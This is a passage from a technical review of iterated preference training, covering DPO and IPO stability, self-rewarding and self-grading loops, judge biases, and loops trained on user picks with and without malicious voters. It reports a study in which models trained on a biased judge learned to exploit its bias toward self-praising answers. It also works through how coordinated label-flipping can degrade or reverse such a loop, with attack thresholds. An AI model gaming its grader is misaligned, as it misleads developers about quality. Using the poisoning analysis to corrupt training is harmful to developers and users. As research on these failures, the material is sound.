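The condition also shows that the policy may not settle even with a fixed reference. With α = 0, s = 1 and τ = 0.1, DPO's policy circles even if each answer beats the next only 55% of the time. If half of the sampled answers come from a fixed source instead, the second term falls from 1.33 to 0.33 and the balanced state becomes stable.

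They also prove a condition under which an IPO loop converges to a single fixed point from any starting policy, whatever the preferences:

α + (s/2τ) · ‖P − ½‖ < 1

where ‖P − ½‖ measures how strongly the preferences depart from indifference, as the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the symmetric cycle with a = 0.2, α = 0 and s = 1, it guarantees convergence if τ is above about 0.17, while the instability result applies below about 0.12, and neither settles what happens in between.

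In the worst case, the norm is (K − 1)/2 for K possible answers. With a fixed reference, fully on-policy sampling and 1,000 answers, the guarantee could then require a τ of about 250, while Dong and colleagues used 0.1. The condition is more useful for showing which settings help, namely a smaller α, a smaller s and a larger τ.

Convergence also doesn't mean the fixed point is good. The fixed point doesn't depend on the initial policy, so a poor start does no lasting harm, but the labeler's errors are part of P and so affect the fixed point.

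### Collapse onto one answer

When the preferences have a consistent order, the policy concentrates on the top answer. Chen and colleagues prove that with a fully moving reference, the top answer's probability tends to 1. From some round on, the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability, also falls every round. With α below 1, other answers keep some probability, but it can be very small.

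Their bound for DPO shows how small. Let δ be the smallest difference in average win rate between neighboring answers in the ranking, counting only opponents from the fixed source and weighting them by their share 1 − s. The sigmoid function rises by at most a quarter per unit, so DPO needs a score gap of at least 4δ to reproduce a win-rate gap of δ. If the fixed reference gives all answers equal probability, the top answer's probability eventually stays above

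1 − 1/(e^c − 1), with c = 2δ/(τ(1 − α))

With δ = 0.05 and α = 0.9, the bound guarantees the top answer a probability of only 42% at τ = 1, but more than 99.99% at τ = 0.1.

Their corresponding bound for IPO has an extra factor s in the exponent, which appears to be a mistake. The factor suggests that more on-policy sampling drives the collapse, but in their update rule the difference in win rates has weight 1/τ whatever s is, and sampling affects only which opponents the answers are compared with. Even a loop that samples entirely from a fixed source concentrates if the reference moves.

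They also argue that a more diverse reference can't fundamentally prevent concentration, because repeated rounds dilute the influence of any fixed source. The recursion supports a weaker claim, that the accumulated shift outweighs the reference's influence when τ(1 − α) is small. With α below 1, the final policy's log-odds are the fixed reference's log-odds, at full strength, plus the accumulated shift, so a reference that gives the labeler's favorite low odds still offsets part of the shift.

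### Simulations with human ratings

To see whether these patterns occur with less artificial preferences, Chen and colleagues used Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset, in which people rated 35,331 model answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took 7,497 prompts with four answers each. For every pair of answers, they chose one of the five qualities at random and converted the difference in ratings into a win probability, so that a one-point lead gives a 73% chance of winning. The resulting preferences put the answers in a consistent order for 4,924 prompts and formed a cycle for 118. The researchers left out the remaining prompts, which fit neither definition.

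They then applied the exact update 3,000 times to each case. In the cyclic cases, IPO's oscillations grew with α and with s/τ, while DPO's grew with s and 1/τ but depended little on α. In the ordered cases, the final entropy fell to nearly zero as α or 1/τ increased. Increasing s slightly raised the final entropy for both methods, contrary to what the IPO bound suggests.

This may be because randomly chosen qualities sometimes make comparisons with a weak opponent the most informative. If A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 55% of the time, but A beats C 95% of the time, comparisons with C separate A from B far better than comparisons between A and B. Once the policy stops writing C, sampling from it therefore slows the concentration. On-policy sampling can speed up or slow down the growth of an error, depending on the preferences, but its effect here was small next to that of τ.

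These simulations show that the mathematics applies beyond hand-picked matrices, but they aren't evidence about trained models. They used no language model, each policy had only four answers to choose from, and no published loop has run for close to 3,000 rounds. The cycles come from comparing different pairs on different qualities, which a labeler with one consistent standard wouldn't do. Even with such comparisons, only 1.6% of the 7,497 cases were cyclic.

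### If the preferences themselves are wrong

Chen and colleagues treat P as the true preferences. But their theorems hold for any matrix of the required kind, so P can instead represent the labeler's actual choices, including errors. The following consequences are inferences from their results.

If the labeler's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a biased reward r̂ in place of the true reward r*, its preferences still have a consistent order, so the collapse theorem applies unchanged. The policy concentrates on the answer the labeler ranks first. If that answer is wrong, the error can't be detected from the loop's behavior, because the policy converges as smoothly as it would with correct labels.

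Randomly flipping labels at rate ε makes the loop more stable. It multiplies every entry of P − ½ by 1 − 2ε, which for IPO is equivalent to dividing τ by 1 − 2ε, so collapse becomes weaker and cycles become less likely. In the DPO example with a cycle of 55%, a fixed reference and τ = 0.1, a flip rate of 7% is enough to stop the policy from cycling.

Deliberately flipped labels can create a cycle where none existed. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time. If an attacker reverses every label between A and C, the preferences form the symmetric cycle with a = 0.1. With DPO, a fixed reference and τ = 0.1, the balanced state becomes unstable once more than about 43% of the sampled answers come from the current policy. The loop would then circle among the answers instead of settling on A.

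Chen and colleagues ran one test with imperfect labels. For one ordered and one cyclic matrix, they replaced each win probability with the share of wins in five simulated comparisons, and repeated this 50 times. They drew the comparisons once per run and reused them in every round, so chance errors acted like a permanent bias. An answer that should win 73% of the time loses most of five comparisons about one time in eight, so some runs must have started with the preference between two answers reversed.

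The overall patterns of convergence, collapse and oscillation remained. With mild settings the runs stayed close together, but with a small τ or a large α, runs from the same true preferences differed widely in when they collapsed or how they oscillated. DPO was the more erratic of the two methods. The simulations didn't include labels that change from round to round, so they don't test the prediction that independent errors grow only as √T.

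## When the model grades its own answers

Unlike a frozen labeler, a model that grades its own answers changes with training, so a mistake in one round can alter the labels in all later rounds. The outcome depends on how closely the grades change with the policy and on whether the model was mostly right at the start.

### Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding

Before starting their training loop, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of graded answers. An earlier version of the model wrote the gradings, and the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers in the same order as human annotators had.

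These human-checked examples improved the judge more than the loop did. The judge agreed with human rankings of answer pairs 65.1% of the time without the examples and 78.7% with them. One round of training on self-made labels raised this to 80.4%, and a second raised it to 81.7%. But the test pairs came from a fixed dataset, so these figures don't show how well the model judged the longer answers it was writing by then. When it gave an answer full marks, people also ranked that answer highest 41.5% of the time before the loop, 44.3% after one round and 43.2% after two.

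Yuan and colleagues also used a model outside the loop, Anthropic's Claude 2, to decide when to stop training. After every 200 training steps, Claude 2 compared the latest answers from the model being trained with those from its previous checkpoint.

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained the model's grading as well as its answers. Starting from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they had the model write seven answers to each prompt and grade each answer 11 times. For the answer whose grades varied most, the model then compared its gradings two at a time and decided which was more accurate. They used DPO to train the model on the pairs of answers and, in the first two of four rounds, on the pairs of gradings.

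They also corrected for the judge's preference for long answers by choosing the shortest answer with a score near the top as the winner and the longest with a score near the bottom as the loser. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 and average answer length, which Wu and colleagues measured in characters, as Yuan and colleagues probably did too. Only Wu and colleagues' win rates are corrected for length.

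| Rounds on self-made labels | Yuan and colleagues | Wu and colleagues, without judge training | Wu and colleagues, with judge training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9%, length 1,092 | 25.5%, length 1,943 | 25.5%, length 1,943 |
| 1 | 15.4%, length 1,552 | 26.9%, length 1,983 | 27.9%, length 1,949 |
| 2 | 20.4%, length 2,552 | 30.4%, length 1,940 | 32.7%, length 2,001 |
| 3 | not run | 34.9%, length 1,967 | 35.5%, length 2,064 |
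| 4 | not run | 35.5%, length 2,005 | 39.4%, length 2,003 |

In Yuan and colleagues' training loop, answers grew by 460 characters in the first round and by 1,000 in the second. This is consistent with an error that compounds, but the second round also had more training pairs (6,942, against 3,964 in the first), which could explain the larger increase. Yuan and colleagues didn't measure whether the judge's preference for length grew.

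With the length correction, answers stayed at about 2,000 characters for four rounds. When Wu and colleagues switched the correction off for the fourth round, the average rose to 2,212, whereas it fell to 2,003 with the correction on.

They also tested whether the labels got worse over the rounds. Each round's judge ranked seven answers written by the original model, and GPT-4 then compared the judge's top and bottom choices. GPT-4 agreed with 61.7% of these pairs before the loop and 64.5% after four rounds with judge training, counting ties as half. By GPT-4's standard, more than a third of such labels were wrong throughout, but the share did not grow. GPT-4 also judged the benchmark, so any biases it shares with Llama would make both results look better.

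The model's preferences among its own gradings became more extreme. Before training, it preferred the grading with the higher score 63% of the time, and after one round 98% of the time. On the log-odds scale, this preference grew about sevenfold, from 0.53 to 3.74. The model also preferred whichever grading came first more often, with the rate rising from 44% to 68% of comparisons. Wu and colleagues report that this position bias prevented further improvement from judge training in the third round.

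The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. This increase did less harm than one might expect, because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change which answer scores higher. It does harm when scores reach the maximum and good answers tie with better ones, a limitation that Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

An outside labeler wasn't clearly better. Replacing the model's own grades with those of Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model, gave a win rate of 24.6% after one round, compared with 27.9% for self-grading. The suspected reason is the reward model's preference for longer answers.

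### Judges that favor their own output

Language models often rate their own answers above those of people or other models. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reviews earlier experiments that found this bias in many popular models and traced part of it to a model's ability to recognize its own text. The bias grew when a model repeatedly revised its text using its own feedback. Those revisions didn't change the model's weights, so this isn't evidence about training.

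A model's preference for its own answers is an error only if those answers aren't better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures self-preference against the verdicts of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The style of the answers and the data used to fine-tune the judge both affected the bias. A self-grading loop changes both in every round, so self-preference could plausibly grow or shrink.

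In the loops above, though, a general preference for its own answers can't bias the model's choices, because it wrote both answers in every pair. That preference matters when pairs mix sources, for example when new answers compete with answers from an older model or a person. Even when the model wrote both answers, it may favor the one more typical of its own writing. This bias does affect the labels, and each round of training then makes the model more likely to write such answers.

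Several results suggest that a policy can exploit a judge's biases, although none comes from a loop in which the model judges itself. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave a judge an artificial bias toward answers that praise themselves, then trained models on its scores. On both datasets, the models learned to exploit the bias and did worse on tests from the same domain than models trained without it, scoring 23.7 instead of 33.3 on one and 36.1 instead of 47.4 on the other. Some of the affected models changed much less on general benchmarks, so a developer who checked only general benchmarks might have missed the problem.

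The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which one model repeatedly judged another's output. The judge's scores kept rising while the true quality of the output fell, again without any change to the weights.

Separate reward models have similar biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that they still had problems with length, flattery and overconfidence, and were also biased toward the styles of particular language models. Using a separate reward model instead of the model's own grades can therefore replace a bias that changes with training with one that stays fixed.

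### Grading by probability

To analyze self-grading mathematically, Fu and colleagues replace the written grade with a simpler quantity. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current policy gives it:

r_t(y) = log π_t(y)

In each round, the current policy generates pairs of answers, and training fits the differences between their rewards, using that same policy as the reference. Each round therefore replaces the reference completely. The loop uses no outside input beyond the starting model.

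The policy condition number κ_t measures how undecided a policy is. It is 1 divided by the probability of the policy's most probable answer, averaged over prompts. If that probability is always one half, κ_t is 2. Long answers make κ_t very large. If the most probable next word has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, so κ_t is about 38,000.

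Their first theorem concerns a single round. Call a round a failure on a prompt if the new policy gives its own favorite a probability of at most one half. The theorem says that, for some hard problems, every self-rewarding algorithm fails on at least about this share of prompts:

√(κ_0 · log|Π| / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons and |Π| is the number of policies available to training. If κ_0 · log|Π| is about as large as n, no algorithm is reliable in one round. The threshold of one half matters for greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next word. If a complete answer has more than half of the probability, each of its words must be the most probable next word, so greedy decoding produces that answer. Below one half, it may produce a different one.

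The second theorem covers T rounds. Up to constants and logarithms, the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its favorite a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

(1/(γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ_0 / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

The number c is the lowest probability that any round's policy gives its most likely answer on any prompt. The margin γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. The starting model appears through κ_0 in the second term, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

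The proof shows that after T rounds, κ_T is at most U + q^T(κ_0 − U), where U is a fixed point and q is roughly 1/(1 + √(nc)). With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, q is about 1/11, so the bound on any excess over U shrinks about elevenfold per round.

Fu and colleagues conclude that self-rewarding first stabilizes the policy and then lets it learn efficiently. They call this "a theoretical safeguard against model collapse", in which a flawed starting model amplifies its own biases.

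### What the theorem guarantees

The exact solution of one round shows what the loop does. Putting log π_t in place of r̂ in the formula for the new policy gives

π_(t+1)(y) = π_t(y)^(1 + 1/τ) / Z

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 increases the ratio of larger ones to smaller ones without changing their order. The starting model's most probable answer therefore stays the most probable in every round, whether it is right or wrong. The log-odds between any two answers grow by a factor of 1 + 1/τ each round. At τ = 1 they double, as in the first section's table for a self-reinforcing error.

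Suppose a prompt has two plausible answers and the starting model gives the wrong one 55% of the time. The table shows the wrong answer's probability when 1/τ = 0.5.

| Reference policy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 8 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (α = 0) | 57% | 59% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Halfway (α = 0.5) | 57% | 60% | 67% | 73% | 90% |
| Moving (α = 1), as in the theorem | 57% | 61% | 82% | 99% | over 99.9% |

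With the moving reference, the loop reaches near certainty in eight rounds. A starting share of 51% would reach 91% in ten rounds. Near certainty is a success by the theorem's definition, because the policy gives its own favorite almost all the probability. The theorem doesn't involve true rewards or correct answers. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external preference, but the word "safeguard" suggests a protection against bias that the theorem doesn't provide. Their proof bounds how often the new policy gives too little probability to the previous policy's favorite, so it relies on training to reinforce whatever the model already preferred.

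The condition number κ also can't detect collapse onto one answer, because a policy that always writes the same answer to a prompt has κ = 1, the lowest possible value. Fu and colleagues first define a large κ as a sign of a diffuse, uncertain policy, but in the appendix they describe growth in κ as a sign that the model is becoming narrow and overconfident.

Extra rounds can shrink the bracket by at most half, however many there are, so the claim that they overcome a poor start is weaker than it looks. Since c is the lowest favorite probability over all rounds, including round 0, κ_0 can't exceed 1/c. The term 1/√c is therefore at least as large as √κ_0.

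For example, suppose the starting model gives its favorite answer a probability of 50% on half of the prompts and 10% on the rest. Then κ_0 is 6 and c is at most 0.1. With c = 0.1, the bracket is 5.6 after one round and 3.2 after infinitely many. According to a corollary, about log(cκ_0)/log(1 + √(nc)) rounds are enough to remove the starting model's influence, but cκ_0 is never above 1, so this formula never gives a positive number of rounds.

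The penalty is also very weak in the case the theorem covers, which requires β to be at most about 1/√n. The main text gives the penalty a weight of 1/β, but the proof uses β as the weight, so the proof's β is τ. With 10,000 comparisons, τ would be about 0.01, and the exact update would raise every probability to the power 101. A wrong answer that starts at 55% would rise to over 99.9999% after one round.

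Self-grading can still raise average accuracy. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 55% on three quarters of prompts and 45% on the rest, where it slightly prefers a wrong answer. With a moving reference and 1/τ = 0.5, the share of correct answers rises from 52.5% to 66% after five rounds and 75% after eight. Over the same rounds, the right answer almost disappears on the other quarter of prompts. A benchmark score can therefore rise while the model gets worse on some prompts, and it can't rise above the share of prompts on which the model initially preferred the right answer.

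Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this kind of process sharpening. They write that it is unclear in advance whether a model's self-reward is related to performance, but take the success of earlier self-training experiments as strong evidence that it often is. On this view, the answers a model samples don't reliably reflect the knowledge it contains, and sharpening makes them do so. Whether this works depends on whether the most probable answers are also the best ones.

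Fu and colleagues justify their choice of reward by citing *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), which found that a model's confidence outperformed other reward methods. But Du and colleagues averaged the probabilities of only the words in the final answer, and their training method also used whether the answer was correct. Their result therefore doesn't show that a loop works with whole-answer probabilities and no outside check.

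A log-probability reward also differs from the written grades that Yuan and colleagues used. Every extra word lowers an answer's probability, so this reward tends to favor short answers, whereas their model's answers more than doubled in length. The theory doesn't cover this difference because it assumes that all answers have the same length.

### When a self-grading loop settles

The two cases so far can be combined in a simple model. A frozen labeler's scores don't respond to the policy at all, while a log-probability reward follows it one for one. Most judges probably fall somewhere in between. Let D_t again be the change in the log-odds of B over A since the start, and let b be the labeler's initial score gap in favor of B. Suppose that this gap moves by k for each unit of drift in the policy, so that after round t it is b + k·D_t. If training reaches its exact solution, then

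D_(t+1) = (α + k/τ) · D_t + b/τ

The number k is the feedback gain. For k of zero or more, the loop settles only if

α + k/τ < 1

and it then settles at D = b/(τ(1 − α) − k). This is a simplified model with two answers and a linear response, not a published theorem. The condition has the same form as the one that Chen and colleagues proved for a labeler with fixed preferences, where the on-policy share and the strength of the preferences take the place of k.

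With a moving reference, any positive feedback turns the linear growth seen with a frozen labeler into exponential growth. With a fixed reference, the loop now settles only if τ is larger than k. Yuan and colleagues used τ = 0.1, so even with a fixed reference, their loop would settle only if a unit of drift in the policy moved the judge's score gap by less than 0.1.

Feedback also carries one-time errors into later rounds, even with a fixed reference. A bad batch of labels changes how the model grades, so the effect in each later round is k/τ times the effect in the round before. If k/τ is above 1, the effect grows even though every later label comes from the model's normal grading.

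If each round of training covers only a fraction h of the distance to its target and continues from the previous weights, the growth factor becomes 1 − h(1 − α − k/τ). The threshold stays the same, but growth and decay both slow down. For example, with a moving reference, k/τ = 0.5 and h = 0.1, the drift grows by 5% per round, in addition to the steady push from b. The 5% growth alone would double the drift in about 14 rounds.

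A negative gain means the labeler counteracts changes in the model's answers, for example by giving long answers lower scores as answers get longer. The loop can then settle even with a moving reference, as long as k is above −2τ. Below that, the correction overshoots by more each round.

Developers could estimate k by having each round's model grade the same fixed pairs of answers, then comparing the change in score gaps with the change in the policy's log-odds. Wu and colleagues did the grading step by having successive judges rank the original model's answers, but reported only how often the rankings agreed with GPT-4. Mixing human comparisons into every round, as the DICE method does, would lower k because those labels don't change with the policy.

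### When self-labeling removes errors

Training a model on its own predictions can also correct wrong labels. In *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024) studied a classifier that sorts examples into two categories and is trained on labels of which a random share p is flipped. They then replaced every label with the classifier's own prediction and trained again. They prove that the second classifier is more accurate than the first if p is close enough to one half and, ignoring constants and a logarithm, the number of examples n is between d/(1 − 2p)² and d²/(1 − 2p)², where d is the number of features. They suspect that the upper limit on n comes from their method of proof.

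The method works because the classifier can't memorize every label. It has to find a pattern that fits many examples, and randomly flipped labels don't form one. The two categories must also be far enough apart. In a simulation, retraining raised accuracy from 89% to 97.7% when the categories were widely separated, but didn't help when they were closer together with the same amount of noise.

They also tried this on real images whose labels they had randomized to protect privacy. In the noisiest test on CIFAR-10, a set of photos in ten categories, only 32.6% of the given labels were right. After training, the model's predictions were right for 59.3% of the same images. The prediction matched the given label on 31% of the images, and 76.2% of those labels were right. Accuracy on new images was 57.8% after the first training, 60.1% after retraining on all the predictions and 63.8% after retraining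 only on the matching ones.

Self-distillation is a related technique in which a model learns from its own predicted probabilities instead of its yes-or-no choices. Das and colleagues cite earlier theory showing that it also helps with noisy labels, though under stronger assumptions.

A calculation shows when the effect carries over to preference training. Suppose the model can't tell 25 similar comparisons apart, so it learns the majority label for all of them. If each label has a 30% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time, so relabeling all 25 with the majority removes most of the errors. But if a bias makes each label wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 85% of the time, and relabeling erases many of the correct labels. Keeping only the labels that match the model's predictions also discards the evidence against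 the bias.

Self-labeling thus helps when the errors are random, the model generalizes across many similar comparisons, and most labels within each group of similar comparisons are correct. A labeler that prefers longer answers does not meet these conditions on pairs where the longer answer is only slightly worse, because it picks the wrong answer most of the time. The result also covers only a single relabeling of fixed examples, not a loop in which the policy keeps writing new answers. In the calculation, relabeling the examples a second time has no further effect.

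Many preference loops already include this step. A reward model trained on noisy human comparisons learns the pattern in them, so its labels can be more accurate than the individual human labels it learned from. Labeling new answers with the trained policy would repeat the step, but it would help less because most of the random errors are already gone.

How developers turn predictions into labels also matters. Suppose developers use the scores implicit in a DPO-trained policy, τ·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], to relabel the training pairs and then train again with the same reference. If they draw each label at random with the predicted probability, the exact solution is the policy they already have. Here k equals τ and α is 0, so the loop is on the boundary, where errors neither grow nor fade. If they always pick the answer with the higher score, training strengthens the policy's existing preferences,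 whether or not they are correct.

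## When users or retrained reward models label each round afresh

Users add outside information in every round because they judge what the current model writes, whereas a self-grading model adds none after the first round. Reward models also add outside information if developers retrain them each round on new human comparisons of the current model's outputs. Accidental errors in the new labels differ between rounds, but a taste that most users share, or a group that votes together, produces the same error every time.

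### Training on what users pick

Many image generators show four pictures for each prompt and let the user pick one to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens if developers train the next model on the picked pictures, let users pick again and repeat the process. Each new model learns only to imitate the picked pictures, without using a reward model or the rejected pictures.

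In their model of the choice, the user sees K answers from the current policy and picks each with a probability proportional to exp(r̂), where r̂ is the score that users give it. With K = 2, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If K is very large, the new policy is

π_(t+1)(y) = π_t(y) · exp(r̂(y)) / Z

This is the earlier loop with a moving reference at τ = 1, so T rounds of picking and imitating are equivalent to one round of preference training at τ = 1/T. The loop therefore applies an implicit KL penalty that weakens with every round, even though developers never choose one.

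The loop changes the model more slowly when users see fewer answers, because an answer's probability can grow at most K-fold in a round, where K is the number of answers shown. Suppose two answers start out equally probable and users score A one point above B. After one round, A's probability is 62% with K = 2 and 68% with K = 4, and it approaches 73% as K grows.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r̂) rises in every round by at least

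((K − 1)/K) · Var[exp(r̂)] / M

where the variance is taken over the current policy's answers and M is the largest value that exp(r̂) can take. The loop therefore keeps improving, by the users' standard, as long as its answers differ in score. In the limit, the average reaches M and the variance falls to zero. The policy converges to the starting model restricted to its top-scoring answers, which keep their original proportions. Any answer that users like even slightly less disappears.

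As with a frozen labeler, the loop converges to whatever r̂ scores highest, whether or not r̂ matches the true reward. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of photos in ten categories, and used an image classifier to stand in for the user. When the classifier rewarded airplanes, the generator made almost only airplanes within ten rounds. In a second run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its prediction, whatever the category. That reward doesn't explicitly favor any category, but the classifier is more confident about some than others, and the generator's output became more and more uneven across categories.

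### Mixing in real data

Developers can also mix real examples into each round's training data. If the ratio of picked answers to real examples is λ, the update becomes

π_(t+1)(y) = (1/(1 + λ)) · π_ref(y) + (λ/(1 + λ)) · (the update from users' picks)

where π_ref is the distribution of the real examples, or of answers from the starting model. This limits drift differently from a KL penalty. However much users dislike an answer, it keeps at least a share 1/(1 + λ) of its original probability, because that part of the mixture never changes. A KL penalty sets no such floor.

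Ferbach and colleagues prove that in this loop the average of exp(r̂) stays above its starting level, so users still benefit from picking. They also prove that if λ is below 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence from π_ref never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)). The condition means that picked answers must make up less than 1/K of the training data, or less than a quarter when users see four answers. If users see four answers and picked answers make up a sixth of the data, the KL divergence stays below 0.92. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a mixture with one third picked images kept the categories roughly even, while the average reward rose and then leveled off.

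The KL bound relies only on the fact that no answer's probability can grow more than K-fold per round, so it holds whether users are honest or malicious.

### When some of the users are malicious

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, let a share φ of the choices come from malicious users, whom a rival company might recruit. They treat the honest users' scores as the true reward r*, while the malicious users pick according to a different reward, r_m. With many answers to choose from, the update is

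π_(t+1)(y) = π_t(y) · [ (1 − φ) · exp(r*(y))/E[exp(r*)] + φ · exp(r_m(y))/E[exp(r_m)] ]

where E is the average over the current policy's answers. Multiplying by exp(r*) and averaging gives the change in E[exp(r*)] from one round to the next:

(1 − φ) · Var[exp(r*)]/E[exp(r*)] + φ · Cov[exp(r*), exp(r_m)]/E[exp(r_m)]

The first term is never negative. The second has the sign of the covariance, which measures whether malicious users tend to prefer the same answers as honest ones. If they do, or if their choices are unrelated to quality, the loop still improves. If they tend to prefer what honest users dislike, the second term lowers the average, and whether the loop improves depends on which term is larger.

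Wei and Zhang prove upper and lower bounds of this form for any K, replacing the averages with the smallest and largest possible rewards. The printed bounds fail when the covariance is positive, because the smallest and largest rewards should then be swapped. The formula above still supports the conclusion that a covariance of zero or more does no lasting harm when users see many answers.

The covariance depends on what the current policy writes, so it can change sign during training. If malicious users reverse only the order of the two best answers, the covariance can be positive while the model still writes a lot of nonsense and turn negative once the nonsense is gone. The harm then appears late, as it did with the frozen labeler in the three-answer example.

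### A two-answer example

Suppose answer A has a true reward of 1 and answer B has 0, malicious users reverse these scores, and the starting model gives each answer a 50% probability. The table shows the probability of A, calculated from the update rule for large K.

| Malicious share φ | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 99% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 89% | 97% | 100% |
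| 0.3 | 59% | 78% | 86% | 93% |
| 0.4 | 55% | 65% | 69% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With φ = 0.2, the loop still converges to the better answer, but more slowly, even though the covariance is negative throughout. With φ = 0.4, it stalls with A at 72% from any mixed starting point, so a model that already gave A 99% would get worse until it reached 72%. The corruption has moved the fixed point, so the error persists but stops growing.

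The threshold is the value of φ above which B grows when it is rare. If nearly all answers are A, honest users pick B at 1/e, or about 0.37, times the rate at which it appears, and malicious users pick it at e, or about 2.72, times that rate. B grows if 0.37(1 − φ) + 2.72φ is above 1, which happens when φ exceeds 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. Above that threshold, the limit of A's share is (e − φ(e + 1))/(e − 1).

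Showing users more answers speeds up learning from honest users but makes the loop easier to attack. When users choose between K = 2 answers, a fraction φ of malicious users who reverse the scores has the same effect as random flips at rate φ, and the loop converges to A for any φ below one half. With K = 4, the threshold falls to about 0.38, because malicious users are more likely to see a rare bad answer they can vote for than when they see only two answers, which are usually both good.

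Malicious users also do more damage if they choose more consistently than honest ones. If their scores for the two answers differ by 3 instead of 1, the threshold drops from 27% to about 3% for large K, and a 10% share of malicious users keeps A at 89%. Ordinary retraining has no defense against this, whereas some online learning algorithms have regret bounds that cap the total loss from a limited amount of corruption.

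Mixing in real data doesn't solve the problem either, because it weakens the honest users' influence along with the attack. If half of the training data in the example is real, with A and B equally common, A ends up at 67% without malicious users and at 54% with φ = 0.4. More generally, Wei and Zhang prove that the average of exp(r*) stays above the level of the real data if the covariance is positive in every round. If it is negative in some round, the guaranteed minimum drops below that level by an amount proportional to φ.

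### Experiments with a fifth of the labels flipped

Wei and Zhang tested this with an image generator rather than a language model. They assigned each CIFAR-10 category a number from 0 to 9 and assumed that users prefer low numbers, so an image's reward is 10 minus its category number. In each round, the generator made 50,000 images, a reward model trained on pairwise preferences helped select 25,000 of them, and the generator trained on those. They compared clean preference labels with labels flipped for 20% of the pairs, either at random or in a way chosen to do harm.

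With clean labels, the average reward rose steadily and the generator made more and more airplanes, the favorite category. With random flips, the average reward rose slightly and then fluctuated, and the outcome varied a lot between runs, though the generator still made a fair number of images from the two favorite categories. With chosen flips, the average reward fell continuously, and most of the images came from the three least popular categories.

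The same number of wrong labels therefore made the right result weaker and noisier in one case and reversed it in the other. With plentiful labels, random flips should only slow the loop. The fluctuations suggest that labels were too few, so chance errors in each round's reward model pushed the generator in a different direction.

The attack took several rounds to do most of its harm. After one round, the average reward was 6.36 with clean labels and between 5.47 and 5.65 with five versions of the chosen flips. A generator that made all ten categories equally often would average 5.5. The first round therefore roughly canceled the improvement from clean labels, and later rounds made the generator favor categories the users liked less.

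The results were similar on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. With chosen flips, the generator made more images from categories 60 to 99, the less popular ones, and the average reward kept falling. On CIFAR-10, Wei and Zhang also mixed real images into the corrupted training data in different proportions. As in the two-answer example, this moved the mix of categories back toward that of the real data, but not toward what users preferred.

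These experiments favor the attacker in some ways. Wei and Zhang assume that the attacker knows the users' preferences well, can act in every round and knows how many of the flips will succeed. They acknowledge that the attacker may not know this number in practice. But the attack included a penalty for standing out, so filtering out unusual votes might not catch it. Filtering might also remove the honest votes of users with minority tastes.

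### Retraining the reward model each round

Most language model developers optimize the policy against a reward model instead of imitating users' picks directly. In iterated RLHF, they retrain that reward model each round. Wolf and colleagues used their gold reward model to study how best to do this over four rounds.

They used AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions for simulating human feedback. In each round, the current policy, a 410-million-parameter language model, wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the pairs. They trained a new reward model on these labels and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in many small steps. Every 300 steps, the gold model scored the policy's answers to 2,000 other instructions. They ran nearly every configuration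 with eight random seeds.

Because the gold model's labels count as correct, the study measures only whether retraining corrects the small reward model's own mistakes, which come from limited capacity and too few examples. It doesn't show what happens when the labels are wrong.

With clean labels, retraining helped a good deal. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence, and the gap between the small model's scores and the gold model's had narrowed. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds.

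Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using the comparisons from different rounds. Training the reward model on all of them worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Training on only the newest 1,000, or on 1,000 drawn equally from all rounds, also gave much better results than a single round. The full set had 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round, so its advantage may come from its size rather than its variety. The sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the newest data, which supports this, since those two sets differ in variety but not in size.

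Pooling also lowers the on-policy share, so in the fourth round only a quarter of the pooled comparisons come from the latest policy. This did no visible harm with clean labels, because the gold model judges old answers as well as new ones. When labels are corrupted, pooling still has the averaging effect described earlier, but a bad batch from round one stays in the training set, and its influence shrinks only as new labels arrive.

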